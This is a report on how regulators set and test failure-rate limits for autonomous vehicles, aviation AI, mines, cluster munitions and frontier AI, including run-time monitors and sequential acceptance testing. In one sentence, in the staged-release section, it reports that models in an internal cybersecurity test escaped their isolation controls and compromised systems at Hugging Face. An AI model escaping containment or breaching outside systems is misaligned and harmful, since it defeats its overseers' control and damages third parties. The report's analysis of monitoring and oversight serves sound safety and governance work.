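| Document | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's first proposed rules | Assistance and human–AI teaming | Comments closed in March; responses still pending in September |
| EASA's second proposal | Rules for particular areas of aviation | Not yet published in September |
| EASA's concept paper, proposed issue 3 | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation | Consultation ended on 12 August |
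| ED-324/ARP6983 | Machine learning in aircraft and ground systems | Draft, due on 31 December |
| Supplement to ED-324 on reinforcement learning | Gaps in the standard | Draft, due in June 2027 |

A company that wanted to certify a policy trained by reinforcement learning to fly an airliner would have no finished standard to follow. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes the status of EASA's proposals, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives the dates for the joint standard.

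The FAA has started with individual applications. In one, Collins Aerospace replaced a computationally demanding algorithm with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA agreed on what evidence it would accept, including the training data, the intended operating conditions and the test results. But the software is at level D and the pilot makes the decision. Testers can also compare the network's answers with those of the algorithm it replaces, which they can't do for a policy that drives through a town because no existing algorithm provides the right answers.

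### Safety cases and standards for road vehicles

The published standards for AI in road vehicles do not set a common failure rate either. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It covers the safety requirements, training data, testing and monitoring of AI components in road vehicles, and requires an argument that the component is safe enough. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue before a full international standard. UL 4600, a US standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, first appeared in 2020. It requires the developer to produce a safety case, but does not prescribe a technology or a numerical pass mark.

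A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the shuttle, the main claim could be that it collides no more than once per 4,000 hours on its route. The maker would support this with narrower claims: that the test included enough hours, that the weather and traffic matched those in service, that the recorder missed no collisions, and that nobody has changed the policy since. Each narrower claim needs its own evidence, so an assessor who doubts the result can identify which claim is weak.

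Jackson prefers this approach because the developer has to provide evidence about the particular system and can choose how to produce it. He thinks an outsider must be able to audit the argument, which should contain no gaps for the assessor to fill by intuition and no unjustified assumptions, such as that components fail independently. The National Research Council suggests that reviewing a case should cost no more than a tenth of what it cost to build.

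Requiring a safety case leaves open how much evidence is enough. If the shuttle has run 10,000 clean hours instead of the necessary 12,000, its maker could argue that simulations make up the difference. One assessor might accept this and another reject it, even if both did the arithmetic correctly. The maker chooses both the claim and the evidence unless the town restricts them. The town can limit the disagreement by fixing the main claim, including its number and confidence level, and stating which kinds of evidence can count towards it.

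### A simple monitor for a complex policy

A developer can avoid certifying every decision of a learned policy by adding a run-time monitor, a simple device that takes over when the policy is about to cross a limit. Suppose the shuttle has a separate laser sensor and a short program that brakes whenever an object in its path is closer than its stopping distance. At 15 kilometres an hour, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 4 metres per second squared, that distance is about three metres. The program only compares two numbers, without identifying the object as a child or a bin, so an inspector can check it line by line.

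Bev Littlewood and John Rushby worked out how to divide a reliability claim between the two parts. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* gives the result as

*P*(failure) = *C* + (1 − *C*) · *P*<sub>A</sub> · *P*<sub>B</sub>

where *P*<sub>A</sub> is the probability that the complex part fails when it has to act, *P*<sub>B</sub> is the probability that the simple part contains any fault at all, and *C* is the probability that something defeats both together. The formula makes the pessimistic assumption that a faulty monitor always fails when the policy does. The multiplication is valid for the same reason as with the speed limiter.

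The chapter takes one in 1,000 for both *P*<sub>A</sub> and *P*<sub>B</sub>, and the British nuclear limit of one in 100,000 for *C*. The first row below is its example, and the others show what happens when one number changes:

| Policy fails | Monitor has a fault | Both fail from a common cause | Whole system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.01 in 100,000 |
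| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

This approach needs far fewer tests. Showing that the policy fails no more than once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, at 95% confidence. Showing by testing alone that the whole system fails no more than 1.1 times in 100,000 demands would take about 270,000. Once the policy is that good, improving it tenfold hardly reduces the system's risk, because most of that risk already comes from common causes. In the last row, the monitor is almost useless, as could happen if it used the same camera as the policy and mud covered the lens.

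The example is less precise than it looks. The nuclear limit is a rate per hour, but the formula is for failures per demand, so adding them makes sense only if there is about one demand an hour. The one-in-1,000 chance of a fault in the monitor is a judgement, which the chapter supports by listing what could go wrong with the specification and the tools that check it. An assessor who relied only on the record of similar monitors, as in the earlier example of a company's past products, would need 998 faultless ones in a row to justify 99.9% confidence in the next.

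The monitor also needs a safe action to trigger. The shuttle can usually stop, but an aircraft's monitor would have to hand control to a conventional system that can keep flying and perhaps land. This backup could be too complex for anyone to be confident that it has no faults. Even in a shuttle, sudden braking can throw a standing passenger to the floor or cause a rear-end collision, so the developer has to limit false alarms as well as missed hazards. At 30 kilometres an hour, the stopping distance rises to about ten metres. On a narrow, winding street, something is often within ten metres straight ahead, so the monitor might stop the shuttle at every bend.

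Some limits are too hard for a simple monitor to check. The laser can detect an object three metres ahead, but not whether a child on the pavement is about to run out. A monitor that predicted this would probably need a learned model, and the monitor was meant to avoid relying on one. Monitoring a language-model agent presents the same difficulty. A few lines of conventional code can block every refund above £500, but they can't determine whether a customer deserves a refund of £400.

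Regulators may not give the developer full credit for a monitor. Bezzecchi and colleagues list run-time monitors among the methods under study for meeting EASA's objectives, but the agency does not let a developer lower the assurance level of a machine-learning component merely because it is part of a larger system. The developer would have to show that the monitor prevents the dangerous failure, even when bad weather, a wrong map or a mistake in the requirements affects both the policy and the monitor.

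## Failure rates written into existing law

The convention under which states are discussing autonomous weapons already limits how often some mines may fail. Its *Amended Protocol II*, which states agreed in 1996, covers mines, including "remotely delivered" ones that aircraft, artillery or rockets scatter over an area. Soldiers who scatter mines from kilometres away can't record exactly where each one lands, so the protocol requires remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to become harmless by themselves. The protocol has been in force since December 1998 and had 107 parties in mid-2025, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps*.

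### Mines that destroy themselves

The treaty's technical annex sets two limits for remotely delivered anti-personnel mines. States must design and build them so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup mechanism that disables it. Together, the two mechanisms must ensure that no more than one activated mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

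These limits are easy to test because each mine is one trial, a failure is a mine that still works, and an army can lay hundreds on a range and check them four months later. If 29 mines all destroy themselves in time, that shows at 95% confidence that no more than 10% fail. Showing a failure rate of no more than one in 1,000 directly takes about 3,000 mines without a failure.

The backup reduces the number of mines needed to test the second limit. It disables the mine when a part the fuse needs, such as a battery, runs out, so nothing has to switch on. If testers disconnect the self-destruct mechanism, about 300 mines are enough to show that the backup fails no more than once in 100 times. Multiplying that by the self-destruct mechanism's failure rate of one in ten gives one in 1,000, as long as the two mechanisms fail independently. They might not in extreme cold, which could both stop the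 timer and make the battery last longer.

But the treaty does not require anyone to run these tests at a stated confidence level or to show the results to another government. According to a United Nations conference document, each state reports on the steps it has taken to meet the technical requirements, and a group of experts considers matters arising from those reports. The limits also apply to how states design and build the mines, so a state whose mines fail more often in mud than on the test range can argue that it has complied.

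Field evidence is scarce. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office reported that a contractor clearing part of Kuwait after the 1991 Gulf War had found many American scatterable mines that had failed to self-destruct, although the Pentagon claimed a failure rate of about one in 10,000. Those mines predate the treaty, and some may never have armed. The treaty's limits cover only activated mines, so they would exclude any that never armed, but a clearance team has to treat every mine it finds as live.

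Most states have since joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits all anti-personnel mines, including those that destroy themselves. Its members therefore don't need to know how often the self-destruct mechanism fails. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. The 1996 limits will apply to any anti-personnel mines they scatter in future.

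### Cluster munitions and the 1% rule

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that releases many small explosives, called submunitions. Those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In 2001 the US defence secretary, William Cohen, ordered that submunitions entering production from the 2005 financial year must work at least 99% of the time. A 2008 policy extended the limit to use, so that after 2018 US forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their armed submunitions unexploded across the environments in which the forces meant to use them.

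This rule specifies a property, a unit, a number and even the conditions of use. If submunitions fail independently, 299 without a dud are enough to show a dud rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence. A common American artillery shell carries 88, so the test would take only four shells. But independence is doubtful for submunitions that come out of the same shell and land on the same ground.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, has reported that some manufacturers claim failure rates of 2% to 5%, while clearance specialists often find rates of 10% to 30% in the field. It lists soft ground, trees, air temperature and the age of the weapon among the causes of failure, and most of these are absent from tests on a hard, flat range.

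Israel's M85 submunition is the best-documented case. It has a self-destruct mechanism, and its supporters claimed a failure rate of about 1%. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, researchers from Norwegian People's Aid, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and a British consultancy examined places where it had landed. *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007) put the failure rate at around 10%. Calculating the rate requires a count of the submunitions fired as well as the duds. If clearance teams find 49 duds and the remains of ten shells that each held 49 submunitions, they will calculate a rate of 10%. If they missed the remains of five other shells, the true rate is about 6.7%.

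The Pentagon set the 1% limit on duds from cluster munitions, ran the tests and decided when the limit would apply. In November 2017, about a year before the limit was due to take effect, it dropped the deadline. Commanders could keep using older weapons until there were enough replacements, and new weapons could qualify by having features that make duds less dangerous instead of by meeting the 1% limit. In 2023 the United States sent Ukraine older cluster shells with a claimed dud rate of no more than 2.35%, based on five tests between 1998 and 2020. The president had to waive the 1% limit to send them because Congress had put it into export law.

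More than 100 states took a different approach in the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. During the negotiations, some governments wanted to exempt weapons with a low enough failure rate. The final text instead exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, provided each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms. An inspector can check most of these design features by examining one weapon. The cap on numbers also limits the harm if the claimed failure rate is wrong. At a 10% failure rate, a shell with 88 submunitions leaves about nine duds on average, while a weapon with nine leaves about one.

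### The EU's figure for driverless vehicles

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, such as a shuttle on a fixed route. A rate of one death per 10 million hours of operation appears only in a footnote, which calls it "indicative", says that it "could be considered" when a system enters the market, and allows the maker to use other metrics and methods. The binding text requires the maker to define its own acceptance criteria and to show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, meaning a risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

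The footnote specifies no confidence level. To show with 95% confidence that its vehicles meet the EU figure, a maker would need 30 million hours without a death. EU law has allowed makers to register up to 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type a year under a scheme for small series. A maker running 1,500 vehicles for ten hours a day would need five and a half years to reach 30 million hours. Even if there had been no deaths in Waymo's roughly 11 million hours, its record would meet the EU figure with only 66% confidence.

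Counting deaths by the hour also favours slow vehicles, because at the same hourly rate they have more deaths per kilometre. A town that replaced a fast bus with a slow shuttle could meet the EU figure and still have more deaths per passenger journey than before.

The JRC, the Commission's research centre, explains in its guidance that the figure comes from EU accident data and does not account for how well competent and careful drivers perform. The guidance is voluntary and describes three ways to estimate the remaining risk. A maker can simulate many scenarios and weight each by how often it occurs. It can also run its current software in simulation against complete records of earlier trips. Or it can break a rare failure into several more common ones that must happen together, and measure how often each occurs on the road. Multiplying the results is valid only if those failures are independent,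 which the JRC expects the maker to justify from the system's design. The JRC recommends combining an estimate from any of these methods with qualitative arguments.

The same regulation contains other numbers that an inspector can test in an afternoon. At speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 kilometres an hour. If something hides the pedestrian, it must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 kilometres an hour. For a vehicle that cuts in ahead, the regulation sets a threshold on the time to collision, meaning how long the two would take to collide if neither changed speed. The automated vehicle must avoid the collision whenever that time is longer than

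*v*/(2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2

where *v* is the difference in speed, *β* is the strongest braking allowed, *ρ* is the 0.1 seconds the system has to react, and *τ* is the time it takes to reach full braking. When the automated vehicle is closing at 60 kilometres an hour, the threshold is 1.64 seconds for an ordinary vehicle and 3.63 seconds for one with standing passengers, because hard braking would throw them over.

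These thresholds come from the physics of braking, so both sides can calculate them and a track test can show whether the vehicle meets them. But they don't set a failure rate. Ten passes in a row on the pedestrian test show only, at 95% confidence, that the vehicle fails no more than 26% of the time in those conditions.

The approval authority checks the maker's documents, audits its safety management and verifies its claims through spot checks and independent tests. Once the vehicles are in service, the maker must also report relevant incidents to the authorities and the Commission. Approval means the authority considers the remaining risk acceptable, but the maker stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

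*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but did not change the footnote. It added detailed requirements for cars that park themselves, as a step towards approving them in unlimited numbers. These cars may not exceed 30 kilometres an hour and must avoid colliding with anything in their path. In one test, inspectors place an object in several locations, such as behind a curve or at the top of a ramp, and the car must stop before reaching it. The maker specifies the size of the object, which represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. A maker whose system cannot detect a crawling toddler could therefore specify a larger object, unless the authority objected. The authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand additional tests.

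### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they require a system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The rules come in two parallel texts because European authorities approve vehicles before sale, while US manufacturers certify their own. The text for countries that approve vehicles, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation would count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties objected.

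Neither text relies on a maximum failure rate. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told delegates in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft of the other text sets no quantitative performance requirements. That draft does require that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Taken literally, this requires a failure rate of zero, which no finite test can demonstrate.

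The United States would find it hard to adopt the UN text as a binding standard, because US law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not turn the text into regulation, though American officials may still use it as a guide to good evidence.

The UN rules use a human driver as a benchmark but give it no fixed value. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that treats the "competent and careful" driver as a general concept. Makers must explain how they apply the concept, and may use crash data from real drivers, a model of how a good driver behaves, or both. The guidance does not treat any one approach as better. Suppose that average drivers on a route have 100 crashes per 10 million kilometres, and that sober, attentive drivers have 50. A system with 60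 would pass against the average but fail against the sober, attentive drivers.

Governments are still working out how to apply the rules. GlobalAutoRegs lists a longer guidance text from 13 November and the minutes of a new series of workshops where authorities and industry will compare how they interpret the requirements. In October, Japan proposed examining systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making, because it was concerned that investigators might be unable to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the cause of an accident. The group has not yet decided whether these systems need separate requirements.

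### Accuracy without a number in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life, but it sets no minimum level for any of the three. The Act excludes military systems and leaves the detailed requirements for road vehicles to vehicle law, so Article 15 does not apply directly to autonomous weapons or to the town's shuttle. Article 15 would apply to a language-model agent that screens job applicants.

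The article requires the provider to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics it used, in the instructions for use. This gives an authority a number to check even though the law does not set one. If a provider declares that its screening tool agrees with expert recruiters 94% of the time, an authority can run the tool on 1,000 new applications and measure the rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. But the provider picks the metric, and a tool that wrongly rejected every applicant with a foreign degree could still reach 94% if such applicants were rare.

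For most high-risk uses, providers assess their own compliance, and national authorities can investigate later. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. If the Commission accepts it, providers that follow it will be presumed to comply with the parts of the article it covers. The standard could therefore do more than the Act to settle what "appropriate" means in practice.

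Article 15 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It is not yet clear how authorities will enforce Article 15.

### Which numbers could be checked

The cost of checking these limits varies enormously:

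| Limit | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mines after 30 days: 1 in 10 | 29 mines | An activated mine that has not destroyed itself |
| Mines after 120 days: 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 mines | An activated mine that still works |
| US cluster munitions: 1 in 100 | 299 submunitions | An armed submunition that has not exploded |
| EU footnote on driverless vehicles: 1 death per 10 million hours | 30 million hours | A death |
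| Article 15 of the AI Act | Depends on the accuracy declared | A wrong output, on the provider's metric |

The cluster-munition figures were unreliable even though trials were cheap. The M85's claimed failure rate was wrong by a factor of about ten because the conditions of use differed from those of the test. A learned policy is more like the submunition than the mine's battery, which runs flat wherever the mine lands. A submunition's chance of failure depends on the ground, the trees and the angle at which it falls, and a policy's depends on the light, the traffic and the weather.

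Outsiders were able to challenge the official dud rate because the failures were physical. A deminer in Lebanon could identify a dud without asking the manufacturer what counted as one. Anyone can count deaths in driverless vehicles in the same way. Outsiders could not check the screening agent this way, because experts may disagree about which applicants it should have rejected. Even a physical definition can leave out failures that matter, as when an army counts only armed submunitions as duds.

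Deaths involving driverless vehicles are too rare to measure before approval. The Commission has therefore suggested also monitoring warning signs such as near misses. In a study listed by GlobalAutoRegs, researchers tested two such measures on records containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A regulator could collect enough of these events in weeks. But a policy could drive at a safe distance for years, producing no such warning signs, and then fail to detect a stationary lorry.

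Field data also have to reach someone who can act on them. In the United States, NHTSA collects crash reports from companies that operate automated vehicles, and is seeking approval to continue for three more years with simpler requirements. California did not need a numerical limit on incidents to bar Waymo from its freeways two days after the company's cars had most recently entered a closed lane. The clearance teams in Lebanon measured failure much better than California did, but they had no authority over the armies whose weapons they were clearing.

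## Setting a pass mark for predictability

A regulator who sets a numerical limit has to accept that the test will sometimes pass a system that breaks the limit or fail one that meets it. Quality engineers call the chance of the first error the "consumer's risk" and the chance of the second the "producer's risk". The Safety and Reliability Society's *Reliability Demonstration*, a chapter of a defence manual, tells planners to agree on both before a test begins. A 95% confidence level fixes only the consumer's risk, by giving a system exactly at the limit a 5% chance of passing.

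### How often good systems fail

Suppose a regulator allows a payments agent one wrong payment in 10,000 and asks for 95% confidence. By the rule of three, the shortest test is about 30,000 payments without an error. An agent's chance of passing depends on its true error rate:

| True error rate | Compared with the limit | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | Twice as bad | 0.25% |
| 1 in 10,000 | At the limit | 5% |
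| 1 in 20,000 | Twice as good | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Ten times as good | 74% |
| 1 in a million | 100 times as good | 97% |

A developer that wants a 95% chance of passing needs an agent nearly 60 times better than the limit, so the standard is far stricter in practice than as written.

More than 5% of the approved agents may break the limit, because the 5% is only the chance that an agent barely over the limit passes. If developers submit 90 such agents and ten that are ten times better than the limit, about 4.5 of the bad agents and 7.4 of the good ones will pass on average. Nearly 40% of the approved agents will then break the limit. The test limits how often a bad agent passes by luck, but it doesn't show how good an agent is. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about driver-assistance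 systems.

How strict a test should be depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose human drivers cause 100 injury crashes a year on a city's taxi routes. If a robotaxi fleet would cause only 20, wrongly rejecting it leads to 80 extra injury crashes a year. If the fleet would cause 120, wrongly approving it leads to 20 extra a year until someone notices and withdraws it. If good fleets are at least as common as bad ones, a test that fails most good fleets does more harm than one that approves every fleet. The balance is reversed for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because one wrong approval could do more harm than years of delay. Regulators may still lean towards strictness in both cases, because people injured by an approved fleet can complain, while nobody can identify the people a rejected fleet would have spared.

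In defence, the buyer bears most of the consumer's risk. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) explains that the US government commits to large purchases before reliability problems become evident. *Summary of the National Research Council Report on "Reliability Growth"* (Fries, Cherry and colleagues, 2015) adds that the Pentagon often fields systems that haven't demonstrated adequate reliability because it perceives an urgent need for them.

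### Allowing failures and stopping early

A longer test that allows some errors is fairer to good agents. In every row below, an agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing:

| Errors allowed | Payments needed | Pass rate if twice as good | Pass rate if ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 78,000 | 46% | 99% |
| 12 | 194,000 | 82% | Over 99.9% |

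The regulator has to choose the row before testing starts. If the developer can extend a failed test of 30,000 payments to 47,000 with one error allowed, and then to 63,000 with two, the chance of passing an agent whose error rate is at the limit rises from 5% to over 9%. Allowing errors is also harder to defend in public when each error kills someone.

Sequential testing allows a test to stop early without raising the error rates. Abraham Wald devised the best-known method during the Second World War, after a US Navy captain asked for a rule for ending gunnery trials early, as Wojton, Medlin and colleagues (2020) recount in *A Review of Sequential Analysis*. After each payment, the tester compares how likely the record so far would be for an agent twice as good as the limit and for one exactly at it. After *n* payments with *k* errors, the ratio is approximately

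*L* = (1/2)<sup>*k*</sup> · e<sup>*n*/20,000</sup>

The agent passes when *L* reaches 20 and fails when *L* falls to one-fifth. With no errors it passes after 60,000 payments, and each error adds about 14,000 to that total. The results are roughly these:

| True error rate | Chance of passing | Average length of test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost none | 3,000 payments |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 85,000 |
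| 1 in 20,000 | 85% | 147,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 70,000 |

All these averages are well below the 194,000 payments required by the fixed test with similar error rates. But an almost perfect agent needs twice as many clean payments to pass as it would in the shortest test. Betschinske and colleagues show that a sequential test with a 1% consumer's risk can require fewer clean miles than the simple test only if it fails more than about 92% of the good systems it is designed to recognise. The main advantage of a sequential test is that the tester can continue after a failure instead of starting again.

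The two rates that the method compares must be separated by a gap, which *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (2018) calls an "indifference region". A smaller gap makes the test longer. Both rates must also be at least as strict as the limit. Betschinske and colleagues found that an earlier proposal for driver assistance compared a barely acceptable system with an even worse one, so it did not limit how often substandard systems would pass.

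Wojton and colleagues find that the Pentagon underuses sequential tests, partly because its test plans fix the number of runs and the budget early. Scoring a run can also take longer than the gap before the next one, and the parties may disagree about whether a run was a failure.

If testing stops before the results show whether a system meets the standard, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) gives an example in which zero, one or two collisions would not prove a vehicle either safer or less safe than the standard. Similarly, zero to five errors in 20,000 payments would be inconclusive for the payments agent at 95% confidence. The regulator can refuse a licence, grant one, or let the agent handle a few payments while evidence accumulates.

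### Five kinds of rule

**A cap on the failure rate** applies equally to a learned policy, a hand-written program and a human, so a regulator can compare them. The main objection is that nobody can demonstrate very low rates before release. A single cap also gives developers no reason to improve once they meet it. British nuclear regulation uses two limits instead, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. A risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

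A pass mark for forecasts rewards developers for telling users when a system will fail, so that users can avoid the failures. But a fixed pass mark favours operators with easy routes. If 99% of trips on a route succeed, an operator who always forecasts 99% has a Brier error of about 0.01 without knowing which trips will fail. If 70% succeed, always forecasting 70% gives 0.21, and an operator who can partly predict which trips will fail might achieve 0.15. A maximum error of 0.1 would fail this operator and pass the one who always forecasts 99%. The regulator could instead measure how much each operator improves on a constant forecast, and limit failures separately.

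A ban on a technical feature, such as learning in service, is the easiest rule to check and can apply before anyone is hurt. An inspector can detect learning by comparing the system's weights on two dates. But a feature is often a poor indicator of danger. An agent with frozen weights can still change its behaviour by saving notes and reading them later, while a heating controller that learns a family's routine is harmless. The amount of computing power used in training is a flawed criterion for the same reason. In its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends using it only as an initial filter, because it can miss dangerous small models and catch harmless large ones.

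A required safety case can use evidence that a failure count leaves out, such as proof that an agent's account cannot delete files. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) sketches a safety case for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) that covers weapons-related capabilities and models that hide their real aims. Ziosi and colleagues object that engineers designed safety cases for mature technology. When risks are numerous and poorly understood, even a well-written case can't rule out hazards that nobody has thought of, so it can give false confidence.

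**Staged release** lets a system operate more widely as its record grows. A town could allow the shuttle 1,000 hours, then let each further stage last as long as all its collision-free driving so far. Ten further stages would bring the total to about a million hours. This is the only one of the five designs that produces evidence from actual use while limiting how many people are exposed. But if the town knew nothing else about the shuttle, each stage would have only an even chance of passing without a collision, by Littlewood and Strigini's calculation. Staged release works poorly if the first failure could be a catastrophe, or if nobody can reverse the release, as when a developer publishes a model's weights.

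A model can affect outsiders even at the research stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate controls for research, internal use and public release. But OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that models in an internal cybersecurity test, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

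### A risk matrix for autonomous weapons

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues argue in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a ban on unpredictable weapons would be hard to apply because unpredictability is a matter of degree. They would instead judge a weapon by the severity and likelihood of the harm it might do. Their method, borrowed from climate science, considers the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and what safeguards exist. The assessor then uses a matrix of five levels of severity and five bands of likelihood to rate the weapon's risk as negligible, low, high or extreme.

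The illustrative matrix is far too coarse for rare failures. Its lowest band of likelihood covers 0 to 20%, so a weapon with a one-in-six chance of causing "serious" harm gets the same rating, negligible, as one with a one-in-a-million chance. It also has no unit of exposure, so the likelihood could be per strike or per war. The researchers describe the matrix as a starting point and propose adjusting for weak evidence, so that a likelihood below 20% based on poor data could count the same as one of 20% to 40% based on good data. This adjustment partly substitutes for a confidence level, but it relies on the assessor's judgement.

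The researchers want a forum of many stakeholders to set the tolerable risk, and name armed forces, civilian populations and humanitarian organisations as relevant. One way to make the trade-off explicit is a formula from legal theory:

*W* = (interference with a legal principle × weight of that principle) / (importance of the military interest × weight of that interest)

A higher result favours protecting the principle. With equal weights, an interference of 4 and an importance of 2 give a result of 2. If an army rates the importance of its own need at 8 instead, the result falls to one-half, which favours the weapon. Whoever assigns the numbers therefore strongly influences the answer. The researchers decline to assign any because people could see them as arbitrary, and they acknowledge that it is hard to define a global community that could legitimately decide. In Geneva, any state can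 block a text, and the civilians most likely to be near the strikes have no vote.

### Thresholds for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards or stop a release. GovAI's *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* describes a more direct alternative, risk thresholds, which limit how much a system may increase the probability of a given harm. For example, a system might be allowed to add at most one percentage point to the chance that cybercriminals cause a stated amount of damage. The paper considers risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate. If the chance is 10% a year without the system, distinguishing it from 11% by counting attacks would take more than 5,000 years of observations. Analysts therefore have to break an attack into steps and estimate how much AI helps with each. The Oxford Martin AI Governance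 Initiative (2025) favours such numerical estimates where modelling is possible, and systematic qualitative analysis where it is not.

Few developers have adopted numerical limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework 0% on whether it states its tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that another framework has numerical limits for biological and chemical risks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, but its procedure for accepting a risk sets no maximum probability and ends in a "holistic judgment".

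Under its *Preparedness Framework*, however, OpenAI accepts more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed dangers. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In September 2026, after gathering more evidence, it judged that its Astra model did meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this required stronger safeguards. Crossing the threshold did not in itself prohibit release. Under the framework, the company's leadership decides whether safeguards are good enough, with oversight from a board committee.

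The EU's code calls for a safety margin to cover uncertainty in the tests and later gains in capability. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave it out. They also criticise measuring only the risk a model adds to a baseline, because developers choose different baselines, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If a rule allows each release to be 10% riskier than the last, ten releases can multiply the risk by 2.6 without breaking it.

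By autumn 2026, OpenAI was calling for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an aspiration because the company doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In aviation, the FAA also sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures, whereas AI developers mostly set their own thresholds.

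### Predictability or harm

Critics of predictability rules argue that predictability is only a stand-in for safety, and a poor one. Three imaginary shuttles show how far the rules can diverge:

| Shuttle | Cap on collisions | Minimum forecast score | Ban on learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the same bollard every morning | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Never collides, but takes routes that nobody can foresee | Passes | Fails | Passes |
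| Never collides, and retrains itself every night | Cannot prove that it passes | Passes if its routes are easy to forecast | Fails |

Only the collision cap rejects the shuttle known to be harmful. Blanchard and colleagues likewise think a highly unpredictable weapon, or part of one, could be acceptable under some conditions if its actual impact were negligible.

Defenders reply that people can avoid a harm only if they can foresee it. Suppose two munitions each select a wrong target once in 1,000 strikes, the first only in snow and the second without a pattern. A commander can avoid the first munition's errors by not using it in snow but has no such way to avoid the second's. A rule that compared only average error rates would treat the two as equal.

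This is a good reason to value predictability, but a rule about harm can take account of it. If the regulator tests each munition together with its commander's decisions about when to use it, the first munition will make no errors and the second will still make one in 1,000, so the regulator does not need to give the first extra credit for being predictable.

A harm rate can't replace a forecast when the law requires a judgement about a particular attack. A commander can't learn from a record of one wrong strike in 1,000 whether tonight's strike, beside a school, is likely to be wrong. A regulator therefore has good grounds to require forecasts from people who must make such decisions. For a shuttle's choice between two safe routes, limiting collisions would be enough.

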